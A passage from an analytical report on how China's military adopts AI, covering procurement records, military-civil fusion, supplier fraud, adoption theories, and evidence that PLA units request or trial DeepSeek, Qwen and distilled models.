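Zhu's proposal is ambitious because it would have AI automate decisions, not just advise the person who makes them. Still, he describes AI as part of a military that also needs hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. He thinks fairly small investments in such deterrents can bring China large strategic gains. An officer who expected superintelligence to make today's arsenals obsolete within a few years would have less reason to recommend those investments.

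*PLA Daily* writers were still pursuing similar themes in November 2026. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an essay on how AI changes thinking in war, Zhang and Meng (2026) assign quantitative work to machines and qualitative judgments to people. For example, a commander could ask a large model to compare the current battle with past wars. Zhu wants algorithms to find optimal plans, but Zhang and Meng think the best plan changes too quickly in a modern battle. They would have AI list the options with their chances and costs, and the commander pick one that is good enough and adaptable.

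China's military seems to be starting from a low level of AI capability. Segye Ilbo, relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, describes a July 2026 article by researchers at the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They wrote that Chinese military AI models mainly answer questions and generate content, that these models perform considerably worse than foreign language models, and that offensive use is still exploratory. They also complained that there are too few trained specialists and that experts hired from industry know too little about the military. Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến* (2026) reports that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology complained the same month that the university's AI lessons lack combat realism, and proposed building the whole course around scenarios for uncrewed combat.

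These researchers want more money and staff, so they have a motive to stress weaknesses. Even so, their complaints are about fairly basic uses of AI. These are far from what Wang and colleagues call the PLA's most ambitious goal, which is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century.

### Does China want AGI at all?

Many Western researchers think China's government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. They mainly cite the AI Plus plan of August 2025, an industrial policy with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rong and Hu's translator, who surveys the debate, calls the plan "diffusion-first".

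Two of the works in that survey defend this view. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI and argued that the story of a race serves Western companies. In *Does China Care About AGI?* (2026), RAND's Kyle Chan found that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and noted that Xi did not mention it at an April 2025 Politburo session entirely about AI.

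Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, argued the opposite in October 2025, writing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of this dispute depends on how to read 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. An official who promotes it may want a machine that can do all intellectual work, or just a model that can handle both translation and customer service. The translator thinks that Johnson took too little account of this ambiguity and that much of his evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Rong and Hu switch to the English letters "AGI" after first using the Chinese term, which is one reason to believe that they mean artificial general intelligence.

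Chinese companies provide better evidence against the diffusion view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the chief executive of Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, has described its purpose in similar terms. However, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A company's ambitions are also not the state's, though the state could take over the companies, as it does in *AI 2027*.

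The diffusion view has a more important gap on military questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no visibility into China's defense sector, where a military AGI program would presumably be. Policy could also change quickly, so documents from 2025 showing little interest in AGI do not contradict a scenario in which the leadership changes its mind in 2026.

On balance, the public evidence fits diffusion better than a state race to AGI, though this is much less certain for the PLA than for the civilian economy. Which view is right may not matter much for the PLA's adoption lag, because a secret AGI laboratory would shorten only the capability lag. Connecting sensors, training officers and cleaning up data would shorten the adoption lag, even if everyone involved thought AGI would never arrive. The PLA could therefore become readier for AGI by getting better at using ordinary AI, even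 if it isn't trying to prepare for AGI.

### Why the 2027 goal says nothing about AGI

The PLA's 2027 goal and the title of *AI 2027* share a year by coincidence. More than four years before *AI 2027* appeared, the Party set the goal for the PLA's centenary in 2027. The scenario's year came from trends in AI.

China would have a centenary goal for 2027 whether AGI were going to arrive that year or were 50 years away, so the goal should not change anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

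A change to the military's centenary goal would be more informative about whether it is preparing for AGI. If Chinese leaders came to expect AGI in 2027, they might add a requirement for advanced AI or move money to it from conventional weapons. In July 2026, Xi instead told the military to meet its centenary targets on schedule, according to TASS. The 2027 target in the AI Plus plan also does not show whether the military is preparing for AGI, because it measures how widely people use AI, not how capable the AI is.

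The deadline may still affect adoption slightly, because officers who have to report progress by August 2027 have a reason to buy AI products and show them off before then, whether or not the products are ready.

### Does the PLA expect too much?

Other PLA writers expected a great deal from AI before Rong and Hu did. Of the 2023 articles that Takagi reviewed, 132 dealt with intelligentization. Forty of those discussed military decision-making, the most common of the four main uses he identified. Some authors predicted that AI would first advise commanders, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. They thought it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. One argument was that AI could learn to fight future wars without studying past ones, much as AlphaZero mastered Go without human examples. Unlike war, though, Go has fixed rules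 and a board that both players can see.

Takagi gives a balanced answer to the question in his title, whether the PLA is overestimating AI. He found PLA authors deeply aware of the problems, including biased training data, enemy deception and weapons that escape control. One view was that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it before a "technological singularity". He worries that they are still betting on AI to create new forms of war in which many of today's difficulties no longer matter, just as cars solved the problem of horse manure in London. He argues that theories that rely too heavily on one new technology fail. His example is Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist whose school in the 1920s expected bombing alone to break an enemy's will, though no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone.

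More recent articles make it less likely that the Chinese military is simply overconfident about AI. In June 2026, the *PLA Daily* warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to alter facts to suit the user's biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). In November, the newspaper's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in command, argued that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it. The newspaper has also insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts it can keep that promise.

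If the PLA is nonetheless overconfident about AI, it would buy systems sooner but could take longer to use them effectively. For example, a theater command might believe a supplier's claims about an intelligence summarizer and get the software six months early by skipping testing. If the summarizer then reports a ship that doesn't exist during an exercise, the staff may go back to reading full reports and resist the next product too. It would be worse if the exercise were too easy to expose the fault and the PLA discovered it in a war. Outsiders who count tenders and contracts would see the PLA as a fast adopter.

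Early enthusiasm for a technology can sometimes help a military, as Takagi's other example shows. In 1940, France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them to support infantry, while Germany had developed a new way of fighting with them. German officers had begun working on those ideas in the 1920s, when tank technology was still new. In the terms used here, Germany won with a positive *C* and a much smaller *A*. The PLA's theorists could hope for the same with AI, but the Germans had years to build tank divisions around their theory. The PLA would not have that long in a scenario where superintelligence follows AGI within months.

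## Does one-party rule bring civilian AI into the military faster?

If superintelligence followed AGI within months, the PLA would have to adopt AI much faster than armies usually adopt new technology. Some Western analysts and politicians think it has an authoritarian speed advantage, because one party controls the army, the government and, when it chooses, the companies. Procurement records provide some evidence that this control helps the PLA buy AI faster, but very little that it helps the PLA use AI faster.

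### The case for an advantage

In a democracy, the military has to persuade people to cooperate. Companies can turn down contracts, their engineers can protest, legislators can hold up the budget, and the best chips go to whoever pays most. The Chinese Communist Party can order a company to cooperate, direct money and chips to it, ignore objections, and get a prototype to a military unit within months. If this works, a good civilian model reaches the PLA soon after its release, while the Pentagon is still negotiating.

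Western proponents usually make part of this argument. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI worldwide, partly through military-civil fusion. Strider is a private intelligence firm, and SCSP is the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization founded by Eric Schmidt. In a letter to the US Secretary of War, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that civilian Chinese firms, including makers of large AI models, advance the PLA's capabilities. The boldest wording comes from the trade press, but it describes China's objective, not a result. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, Beijing wants to "convert civilian building blocks into deployable military effects at short notice".

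McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the policy behind these claims to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has since used it to open the defense market to civilian firms and universities. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that fusion was helping the PLA buy off-the-shelf technology. This evidence doesn't show whether the PLA gets that technology faster than the US military does.

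### Orders with short deadlines

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) provide the best evidence that the PLA buys quickly. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. The paper focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

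One PLA request is for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another is for software that predicts how certain types of events will develop. The PLA also wants to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications, generate deepfakes, and score people's security risk by the dangerous websites they have registered on. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* lists more unusual projects, such as small robots that would latch onto enemy satellites and disable them.

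Many of these requests require a finished project within three to six months of signing the contract. Probasco and colleagues infer from the deadlines and the small budgets that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects many of the projects to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems, so the three-to-six-month figure applies to many small projects, not to the PLA's purchases as a whole. It also excludes the time a unit needs before signing to get money, write the request and choose a winner.

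That earlier period may be long. Observatorio Global UDLAP, the global affairs site of a Mexican university, reports that an anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained about long procurement cycles and strict cost control. This account is secondhand and comes from one person with an interest in easier terms. But it is compatible with the CSET finding, since a firm could wait a year for a contract and then have four months to fulfill it.

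Short deadlines don't require one-party rule either. A buyer gets them by ordering small things and accepting that some will be useless. Probasco and colleagues point to Ukraine, where rapid experiments have quickly improved military capabilities. They also found that many PLA requests require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, would have failed that test throughout the period they studied, even though some requests ask for its models. An older firm can still install an open-weight model for the PLA, but a new company's unpublished product can't reach the PLA that way.

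Counts of AI purchases vary a lot with the definition. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found 1,617 procurement notices since 2020 with one of two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" in the headline. That is about 0.2% of the more than 850,000 PLA procurement records in the database Datenna sells access to. The count includes "smart" security for military buildings, some of which may involve little AI, and it misses any AI project whose headline uses other words. Datenna's later summary page, *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), repeats the same total, so the two cannot show a trend. CSET's count is much larger, though it covers only two years, because CSET used a better search and a broader definition that includes data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

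### Does the Party have to give orders?

The Party can compel companies to help the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organizations to assist intelligence work. But the PLA's public AI purchases look much more like a market than compulsion. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that 3,789 organizations had bid and 1,560 had won at least one contract. Firms have good reasons to compete for even small contracts. A registered military supplier can get subsidies and prestige, and a successful public project can lead to better-paid contracts that the PLA never advertises.

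McFaul and colleagues then looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. They counted subsidiaries with their parent companies and sorted the organizations into three groups. "Nontraditional vendors" are firms that report no state ownership, although many of them almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

| Type of supplier | Contracts | Share of contracts | Published value | Share of value |
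|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

(The number of contracts for state firms is an estimate from their average contract value and the share of their contracts without a published price. The percentages follow from the other columns. Universities' share of the value is probably too low, because 36% of their contracts have no published price, against just over 20% for the firms.)

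Newcomers therefore won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State firms' contracts averaged $747,340, more than four times the average for newcomers. The most successful newcomer, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system.

The best example of fusion working is Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016 by a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute. Two regional governments invested in it. Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues consider this one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. But a drone does not need much AI for reconnaissance, and state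 money and a founder from the state arms industry probably helped Tengden more than any order to cooperate would have.

McFaul and colleagues cannot say whether fusion policy caused any of this. Two-thirds of the newcomers date from after 2010, when Xi's government was trying to attract private suppliers and China's technology sector was growing very fast. Military spending would have attracted some of these firms even without the policy.

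Official American lists of suppliers are limited evidence of whether the PLA is using civilian AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). But a company can meet the legal standard through an affiliation, without ever having sold the PLA a working AI product. The notice in the Federal Register (2026), for example, labels the security company Qihoo 360 a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its affiliation with two ministries.

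### Money and chips

The 2,090 public contracts with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified programs and the budgets of state arms firms presumably contain much more AI money, so public contracts are a poor place to look for any large-scale Party funding of military AI, and their small total doesn't mean that China spends little. The fast, visible part of the system is cheap, but it is growing. From May to December, awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (McFaul and colleagues print 16%, which does not match their own counts).

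The state has more influence over chips. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of policy analyst Charles Sun's article for *The Diplomat*, argues that American export controls have made private Chinese firms more dependent on the state. Nvidia chips are hard to get, so firms that want military contracts build on Huawei's chips, and doing so may have become an unofficial condition for winning a contract. These firms also have a reason to prove their loyalty, and supplying the PLA is a good way to do it.

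That gives the Party real leverage, but a plentiful supply of chips would be much more useful. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was still asking for Nvidia and AMD chips, which suggests that Huawei's did not meet every need. Datenna reports no significant fall in the PLA's chip purchases after the US tightened export controls in 2022, though its chart counts tenders rather than chips delivered. At best, the power to allocate chips lets China protect a few important military projects from a shortage while other projects wait longer.

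### Skipping the argument

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Chinese engineers could hardly organize a similar public campaign against the PLA.

Chinese universities seem just as willing to help. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how Shanghai Jiao Tong University won a military contract for a maritime "kill web" six days after publishing a study of the idea. A kill web connects many sensors and weapons so that any of them can help attack a target. The PLA must have been preparing the purchase before the study came out, so the story is better evidence of how closely a civilian university works with the military than of how long a purchase takes.

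Judging by Maven, the absence of protest presumably saves a military some months. Public debate led the Pentagon to lose Google as a supplier, but the program continued with other companies. According to UDLAP, the US military used its successor, the Maven Smart System, to help identify and strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the recent conflict with Iran.

Silence also makes bad purchases harder to detect. In a more open system, a reporter, an auditor or a rival firm can reveal that an expensive product does not work. PLA writers do discuss AI's general weaknesses in print, but someone who wants to expose a particular supplier has to go through the institutions that bought the product.

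### Faked bids and banned suppliers

Those institutions have had serious trouble with fraud. In February 2026, according to Sun's article, the PLA banned the company Shanxi 100 Trust from all military procurement for one year because it submitted falsified bidding materials. 100 Trust had 266 employees, clearance for classified projects and some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. The company also said Xi had reviewed its products three times. If a firm with those credentials faked its bids, the PLA's checks on less prominent suppliers are unlikely to be better.

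Other cases involve every part of the procurement process:

- **AI and software suppliers.** SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026. More than a dozen leading cybersecurity vendors have received suspensions or permanent bans since 2024.
- **The people who judge bids.** Wei, in *PLA Rocket Force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*, reports that the Rocket Force banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators in 2025, after investigators had reviewed nine years of procurement.
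- **The agencies that run tenders.** South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* describes an agency that lost the right to handle equipment purchases. Military units had to stop signing contracts with it and recover their documents.
- **Universities.** NTD's *China’s Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* reports a permanent ban on the Beijing Institute of Technology for alleged bid-rigging. NTD and the newspaper it relies on, *The Epoch Times*, are hostile to the Party, so this case needs confirmation. If it is true, the PLA has cut off one of its 15 most frequent AI suppliers.

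The cleanup continues. The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025) covers an appeal for information about corruption in air force procurement, and Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) says that investigators are now pursuing academics who do weapons research.

A ban applies to the whole company across the whole military and can extend to affiliated firms, according to Global Law Office (2026), a Chinese law firm advising drug makers on the same procurement rules. A unit whose software supplier is banned may struggle to get its next upgrade. Losing dozens of bid evaluators at once could also slow honest purchases, and the evaluators who remain have a strong reason to avoid risks.

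However, fraud has not visibly slowed buying. Sun says tenders for DeepSeek accelerated during 2025 while the purge of senior officers deepened. He thinks the purge may help small private firms by breaking up the relationships that large state-owned firms relied on. It may also leave the PLA with a less corrupt system in a few years. For now, fraud mainly makes signed contracts weaker evidence. SecurityWeek notes that the penalties were for misconduct in bidding, not for technical failures. The products may work, or testing may not have been thorough enough to show whether they do.

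### From a prototype to a fielded system

Suppose a firm delivers the system for controlling 80 aircraft five months after signing. It has probably shown that the software works in a simulator, or with a handful of drones over a test range. The five months do not include the work needed before a brigade can rely on the system. Every aircraft needs a compatible radio, and engineers have to find out what happens when an enemy jams the signal. The brigade needs trained operators, spare parts, and a rule about who takes over when the system loses contact with 30 aircraft. Someone also has to fund dozens of copies.

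The large number of suppliers makes it harder to get AI tools to exchange data. Of the 1,560 organizations that won AI-related contracts, roughly 1,200 won only one. If a headquarters buys ten tools from ten suppliers and wants each to exchange data with all the others, it needs up to 45 connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With a common data standard, it needs only ten, one for each tool. Central power could save a lot of time here, because the CMC can order everyone to use the same standard. But a standard helps only if units have digital data to exchange and suppliers follow the standard honestly.

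An army that tries 20 cheap tools in a year will probably find a good one sooner than an army that spends five years specifying the perfect tool. Probasco and colleagues think the short deadlines could lead to faster adoption for this reason. But their data cover only the requests, so they cannot tell which prototypes worked. The PLA also gains little from a successful trial if no other unit copies it.

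### Two theories of who adopts first

According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), how soon a military adopts an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the military has to change its organization to use it. The cost depends partly on whether civilian industry makes the underlying technology. Organizational change is harder for a military that is old, defines its main task narrowly, or spends little on experiments.

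Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. Britain built the first ones, but the United States and Japan did more to reorganize their fleets around them. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganization, so money and science were the main obstacles. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because it did not fit their existing organizations.

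Much of the software the PLA buys is cheap by Horowitz's criteria. Civilian firms develop it for civilian customers, and the average contract costs less than a modern tank. Cost is therefore not the main barrier, so the Party's ability to direct money does little to speed adoption. The evidence on organization is mixed. The PLA places thousands of small orders, which is the kind of experimentation that Horowitz expects to help. But it is nearly a century old, and its own writers complain that the services don't share data and that officers struggle to judge a situation. The Party can reorganize the PLA quickly, as it did when it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, but changing how staff officers use a computer's advice takes longer.

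In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economy gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, than from inventing it first. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this to the United States training large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put machines to work in many industries. He has also argued that observers overrate China's technological power because China is better at producing inventions than at spreading them. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the argument to armies. Using electricity as their main case, they conclude that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but with a delay.

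For the PLA, Ding's argument makes the average base more important than the best laboratory. A unit needs someone who can keep the software running, notice when its output is wrong and explain the problem to the supplier. In July 2026, People's Armed Police researchers complained about a shortage of trained specialists, which is the obstacle Ding's theory predicts. The Party can set adoption targets for every unit and may well meet them on paper, but training enough competent people takes years under any government.

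Both theories are based on technologies that could not teach people how to use them. If AGI could speed up its own adoption, the delay Ding describes would shrink, and so might much of the organizational difficulty Horowitz describes. Neither theory can be used to estimate by how much, but democracies could benefit too.

### Where one-party rule saves time

One-party rule helps least with access to models, because anyone can download an open-weight model. It could matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, since the Party could demand a copy. One-party rule probably helps somewhat with purchasing, because firms and universities rarely refuse, officials can favor urgent projects when chips are short, and no public campaign gets in the way. But fraud makes the purchases less reliable, and the three-year rule keeps out some new companies.

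The PLA's willingness to order thousands of small projects gives it an advantage in trials, though a democracy can copy the method. The Party's authority could save the most time in connecting AI to military data, by setting a common standard and ordering files to be shared. The complaints in Chinese journals suggest that it had not managed this by the early 2020s, despite years of trying. Training and doctrine benefit least, because ordering officers to attend a course doesn't make them good at judging a model's answer.

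This limits how much the authoritarian speed advantage can change a scenario. If the PLA needs four years to adopt a model, as in the first section's invented example, and delivering a prototype takes six months of that, instant delivery would save only six months. To save more, the Party would have to speed up the work that begins after the prototype arrives.

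## What is the Chinese military doing with DeepSeek and other domestic models?

PLA units have been asking suppliers for DeepSeek since early 2025, and a few companies say they have delivered products built on it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any unit routinely uses them. The Chinese company's open-weight model R1 upset stock markets in January 2025 by challenging American models at a lower cost, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

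Much of the evidence comes from investigations published in 2025. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, examined military intelligence work for the US security firm Recorded Future. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched the PLA's procurement platform for the Jamestown Foundation. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. A second Reuters investigation, in July 2026, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Jamestown gave Reuters its research before publication both times, so when Jamestown and Reuters agree, they may be counting the same documents.

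The table runs from the weakest evidence of use to the strongest.

| Evidence | Source | Reported cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | AsiaOne | More than 80 on a single technique, not all by military authors | The invention may never leave the laboratory |
| Tenders | Cheung and Lau | Dozens asking for DeepSeek in six months | The unit may receive nothing |
| Contract awards | Cheung and Lau | Several, with no total | Some of the largest bought hardware |
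| Suppliers' claims | Haver; The Jerusalem Post | Three companies | Sellers exaggerate |
| Pilots | Cheung and Lau; AsiaOne | An unknown number, plus one PLA unit's published experiment | Nobody outside knows what came of them |
| Confirmed routine use by a PLA unit | None | None | Secrecy could hide it |

### Papers and patents

The best-known early case involved an American model. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, which they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 13B for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information. They claimed that it could also help with planning, training and command decisions. According to Haver, they conceded in the same paper that existing language models hallucinated too much for direct use in this work.

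Haver also describes six patent applications from 2024, five from PLA institutes and one from a research academy of Norinco, a state arms maker. The PLA inventors wanted, for example, to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The more ambitious Norinco design would fine-tune the Chinese model ChatGLM (train it further on specialized data) with everything from intercepted signals to agents' reports, and use it in every phase of intelligence work. But the inventors only had to describe the nine datasets this requires. Someone would have to compile them before the system could work, and the PLA admits that record-keeping is one of its weaknesses.

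Some published results look too good to be true. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because it gives human planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. The system would have averaged less than five milliseconds per scenario, so unless it ran a great many in parallel, a conventional simulator presumably did most of the assessment.

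Military articles about putting DeepSeek on weapons have similar problems. Cheung and Lau cite authors who like DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and could keep working on a drone that has lost its connection. One article puts DeepSeek at an eighth of the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy reportedly find R1 too large for small vehicles and consider V3, released in December 2024, a more compact alternative. But both models have 671 billion parameters, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. The experts may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek also published, but if not, they are advising the PLA on models they don't know well.

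The criticisms in this literature are easier to believe. V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, response times fluctuate, and evaluators have relied on small samples. Other PLA analysts worry that an enemy could study or manipulate software whose code is public.

### What units ask for

Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices from about six months of 2025 that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. They consider this a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. That daily figure is hard to reconcile with Datenna's database of PLA procurement, which holds about 850,000 records, equal to 34 days of notices at that rate. The platform may count many notices that Datenna leaves out. On either count, DeepSeek appears in a tiny fraction of the PLA's requests.

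Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, Alibaba's model family. It could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen or establish whether all the products had been built. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense industry records by late May 2025, some of them in the same documents, and far fewer to ChatGLM or Qwen. Because these counts overlap, adding them up would overstate demand.

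The requests cover very different kinds of work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, and analyze flight paths and images. The system resembles the hypothetical intelligence summarizer from the first section. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of uncrewed vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

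IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an article on an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, adds more recent cases:

- In January 2026 the PLA was looking for servers on which developers could use Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system.
- In May, apparently also of 2026, the PLA asked for comments on a project that listed four model families: DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax's models and Kimi, from the startup Moonshot AI. All of them had to run on an internal network without internet access, where they would help develop software and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks themselves).
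- A notice of July 2 called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.

IANS also mentions a July 10 notice for a cyber range, a training site where personnel practice attacking and defending computers. The notice calls for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same words from a March 2025 notice, so the two notices may be for the same project.

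The May request could be the most important of these for adoption speed. A unit that specifies four model families presumably wants software that lets it replace the model. With such software, it would have to connect its data and train its staff only once, and could then swap in a better model after retesting. Adopting the second model could take a small fraction of the time the first did. A PLA that had spent years connecting mediocre models to its systems could then start using a much better one quickly.

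### How sure is Recorded Future?

Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, Haver identified only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence, plus fifteen plausible but unconfirmed ones. The three are modest. One buyer wanted a service to collect, translate and analyze websites and social media, and another wanted early warnings of infectious disease. The third, a state shipbuilder's research institute, specified an "OpenAI interface" for a tool that prepares text for language models. Haver infers that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology, but the phrase might refer only to a data format, since many other developers copy OpenAI's interface to make it easy for customers to switch models.

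All three involve information that is public or already digital. A staff that starts with them avoids the PLA's worst data problems but learns little about how to solve those problems.

Haver judges from procurement records that the PLA "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and from a contractor's claim that it is "likely" using them for intelligence. "Adopted" here therefore doesn't imply routine or effective use. Haver considers it unclear how far the PLA will integrate generative AI into intelligence work and how effective it will be. One risk specific to domestic models is that training them to conform to Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective.

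### Contracts and suppliers' claims

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that Cheung and Lau found. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, the supplier that the PLA later banned for falsified bids. The company's defense contracts, all for AI hardware, were worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million renminbi is about $1.4 million). Under a contract like this, a headquarters can receive a server that runs DeepSeek without anyone there having a task for it.

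Haver's judgment on intelligence use is based on the contractor TRS, a data company. TRS says it has built an open-source intelligence model on DeepSeek, and it lists "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the customers. The two named customers are universities, which may use the product for teaching and research. TRS reported 90 new defense customers in 2024, and its whole open-source intelligence business took in about $3.4 million that year. Even if all of that money came from the 90 new customers, they would have paid an average of about $38,000 each, which could cover a subscription but hardly a system built around a unit's own files.

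Another supplier, DataExa, advertises what it calls China's first military large model and claims it serves more than 70 kinds of military task. The company developed the model on a platform that included ChatGLM and Llama. DataExa's reported clients include several PLA theater commands, but Haver does not say which of them, if any, bought the model.

In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that reportedly runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. A language model would be an odd choice for steering at that speed, so DeepSeek may only interpret orders or plan routes while other software drives.

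### Trials and actual use

Cheung and Lau write that pilot tests of some military systems are already underway, but they do not name the units. They do name a group of engineers, who work for a state company and not a military unit. A senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research.

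The best-documented experiment by a PLA unit began with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Researchers in Unit 96941 wanted software that summarizes computer code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to AsiaOne, they had GPT-3.5 write summaries, then used them to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. AsiaOne also reports that GPT-3.5 processed sensitive military code, but the researchers may have used harmless code for this step, since they were trying to avoid showing sensitive code to a foreign company. The unit's identity is also uncertain. AsiaOne calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force because of its number.

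This experiment used distillation, in which developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student usually has less knowledge than the teacher, but it needs much less hardware and its owner controls it. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a similar way to generate training data for a social media monitoring tool. Military researchers have also used distillation to fit image recognition onto drones and to run target recognition in simulated operations at sea, though AsiaOne does not name the teacher models.

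The American models named in these cases are old. Cheung explains that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show the least the PLA can do. Cheung's explanation is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how much more the PLA can do now.

The House committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But they reported, with "moderate confidence", a channel between a cyber intelligence unit and Zhipu, which co-developed ChatGLM. People associated with the unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

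McFaul and Bresnick go further when they write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but their evidence is a set of requests for proposals. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of military AI.

### From release to request

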